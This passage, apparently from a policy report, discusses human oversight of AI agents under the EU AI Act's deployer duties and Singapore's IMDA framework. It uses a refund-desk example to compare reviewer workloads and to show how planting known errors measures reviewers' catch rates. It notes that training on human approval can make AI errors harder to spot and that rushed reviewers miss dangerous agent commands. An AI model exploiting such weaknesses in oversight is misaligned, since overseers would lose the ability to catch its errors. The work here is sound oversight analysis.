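Item (b) is the weakest, because awareness of automation bias doesn't prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers and, by focusing on them, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The developer of the ranking agent can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot decide how many applications each recruiter has to read in a morning.

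### The deployer's duty and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when a system on the Act's list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

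Neither article explicitly mentions enough time or freedom from penalties. A regulator could treat both as part of "necessary support", or argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively without them. But a deployer that gave a well-trained recruiter 500 rankings a day to review could still claim to have met the listed requirements.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that it published on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are:

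- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the ranking agent
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under existing EU product laws, typically because they are built into a product such as a medical device

Stand-alone systems on the EU market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 in any case. A software company therefore has a reason to sell its ranking agent to private employers before December 2027 and then change it as little as possible. An employer could buy one in autumn 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 to train the recruiter who oversees it.

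### Singapore's framework

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, is guidance and not law, but it covers all kinds of agents, so it applies to the refund desk today. It asks organisations to define checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work, and limits that users set for themselves. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the approval system fails or the supervisor is unreachable, the software should refuse the action by default.

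IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. A refund agent does at least one of these for every customer, so a retailer that applied the examples literally would send all 10,000 requests to a reviewer, which IMDA calls impractical at scale. The retailer has to use the size or risk of each payment to decide which ones need review.

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent after scoring every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

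| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Settle them alone, with a regular audit of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the first group as fully reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but it cannot undo what the person read before the next audit.

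IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers. Organisations could track how often each reviewer rejects or changes the agent's proposals and how long they take, and look for those whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate or a short response time may be a sign of careless approval.

These measures are easy to collect, but the same result can have different causes. The refund reviewers change 4% of proposals. If the developer's next version made only 200 wrong proposals a month and the reviewers still caught two-thirds of them, the rate would fall to about 1.3%. It could also fall that far with the present agent if the reviewers became careless.

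### The objection that oversight defeats the purpose

In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that rules requiring human control conflict with the autonomous nature of AI systems, a problem they call the "human oversight paradox". A company that buys an agent to spare people the work gains little if a person has to repeat that work to check it.

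The rules don't require a human to approve every action. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy, and IMDA asks for approval only at significant points. People who use agents heavily already seem to work this way. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

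This answers the objection when some cases matter much more than others, or when checking the work is much quicker than doing it. It is less convincing when every case matters and checking takes as long as doing. A recruiter cannot know that the agent wrongly ranked an applicant last without reading the application, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. In such cases the law does reduce the saving. Supporters of the law would say that a company should not save money by leaving nobody able to notice an unfair rejection.

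Mitchell and colleagues consider a stronger objection, that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that developers train models partly on people's approval, and that tired reviewers approve fluent, confident answers, so training could make errors harder to spot. This is a reason not to treat approval as proof of quality, but it doesn't show that people must do the checking. Where software checks better than people, as in Anthropic's trial, people's time may be better spent setting limits, examining samples and handling complaints.

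### Three ways to spend the reviewers' time

Oversight can save or waste a lot of labour, as the refund desk shows. The agent makes 600 wrong proposals in 10,000, and the reviewers catch 400 of them by spending about three minutes on each case. That takes 500 hours a month, roughly full-time work for three people. If the retailer instead asked them to glance at each case for 20 seconds and click, and they caught only 14% of the errors, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, they would find 84.

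The third option is to spend five minutes on each of the 1,000 largest refunds and let the agent settle the rest. Assume that 200 of the 600 errors are among those 1,000, because expensive claims are more complicated and attract more fraud, and that careful reviewers catch 160 of them.

| How the reviewers work | Hours a month | Errors caught | Errors left | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
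| Three minutes on every case | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0.8 |
| A 20-second click on every case | 56 | 84 | 516 | 1.5 |
| Five minutes on the 1,000 largest refunds | 83 | 160 | 440 | 1.9 |

Reviewers catch more errors per hour with the click than with the three-minute check, but the click leaves 516 errors, only 84 fewer than having no reviewers.

Checking the largest refunds leaves 440 errors, 400 of them small. If reviewers who spend three minutes on every refund catch two-thirds of the errors in each group, they catch about 133 large errors and 267 small ones. The five-minute check of the largest refunds catches about 27 more large errors but misses those 267 small ones. The two methods therefore prevent equal losses if a large error costs ten times as much as a small one, and the five-minute check takes 417 fewer hours.

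This result depends on the errors being concentrated in the large refunds. If they were spread evenly, the top 1,000 refunds would contain only 60 errors. Reviewers who caught 80% of those would find 48, or about 0.6 an hour, which is worse than checking everything.

The harm from a small error also depends on who bears it. A small refund that the agent wrongly pays hardly matters to the retailer, but a wrong refusal may matter a lot to a customer without much money. The retailer could use some of the 417 hours to answer customers who dispute a decision. At 20 minutes each, 100 hours would cover 300 disputes, though this would not help customers who never complain.

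### Planting known errors

The catch rates in these calculations are the figures that a retailer is least likely to know. It can measure them by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", among the real cases:

1. Staff choose past requests whose right answer they have established beyond doubt, and attach a wrong proposal of a kind the agent really makes.
2. They add these cases to the reviewers' queue so that nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The payment system must block them, so that no customer receives money or a letter because of a test.
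3. They count how many the reviewers reject or correct.
4. They tell the reviewers which ones they missed, and why.

Suppose the retailer plants 100 errors in a month and the reviewers catch 67. Their catch rate is about two-thirds, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. At three minutes each, the test has cost five hours. It also allows the retailer to estimate how many real errors the agent made:

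real errors = real errors caught ÷ catch rate = 400 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 600.

About 200 errors must therefore have got past the reviewers, and the agent's unaided reliability is about 94%. The retailer can work this out even if no affected customers complained. Given the margin of error, the true total number of errors is probably between about 530 and 690.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If staff plant obvious mistakes and the reviewers catch 90% of them, the same calculation gives 444 real errors. The retailer will then believe that 44 got through when 200 did. The retailer should copy mistakes that customers, couriers and audits have revealed, and include some in which the summary itself is wrong. Reviewers who miss those may lack information rather than attention, in which case the retailer should change what the screen shows.

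Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim at it. If the retailer dismissed reviewers for missing planted errors, the others would learn to reject anything doubtful. A second person should therefore also check a sample of the proposals that reviewers rejected. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

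The result should also decide how much the agent may do. Let E be the number of wrong proposals the agent makes, r the reviewers' catch rate and T the largest number of wrong decisions that the retailer is willing to let through. The arrangement is acceptable only if

E × (1 − r) ≤ T.

If the retailer will tolerate 300 wrong decisions a month, its reviewers need to catch at least half of the agent's 600 errors. Reviewers who catch two-thirds meet that limit, but those who catch 14% let 516 errors through. In that case, the retailer should either give them more time and better information or reduce the agent's authority, for example by letting it prepare cases for staff to decide. The fact that a person approves each refund does not justify keeping the agent's authority as it is. If a new version of the agent makes only 200 wrong proposals a month, it meets the limit without reviewers, and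 the retailer could let it settle refunds itself.

The retailer would set a separate limit for each kind of decision, stricter for wrong refusals than for small overpayments. It would also repeat the test after every update, because reviewers who have learned to spot mixed-up delivery dates may not recognise the new version's mistakes.
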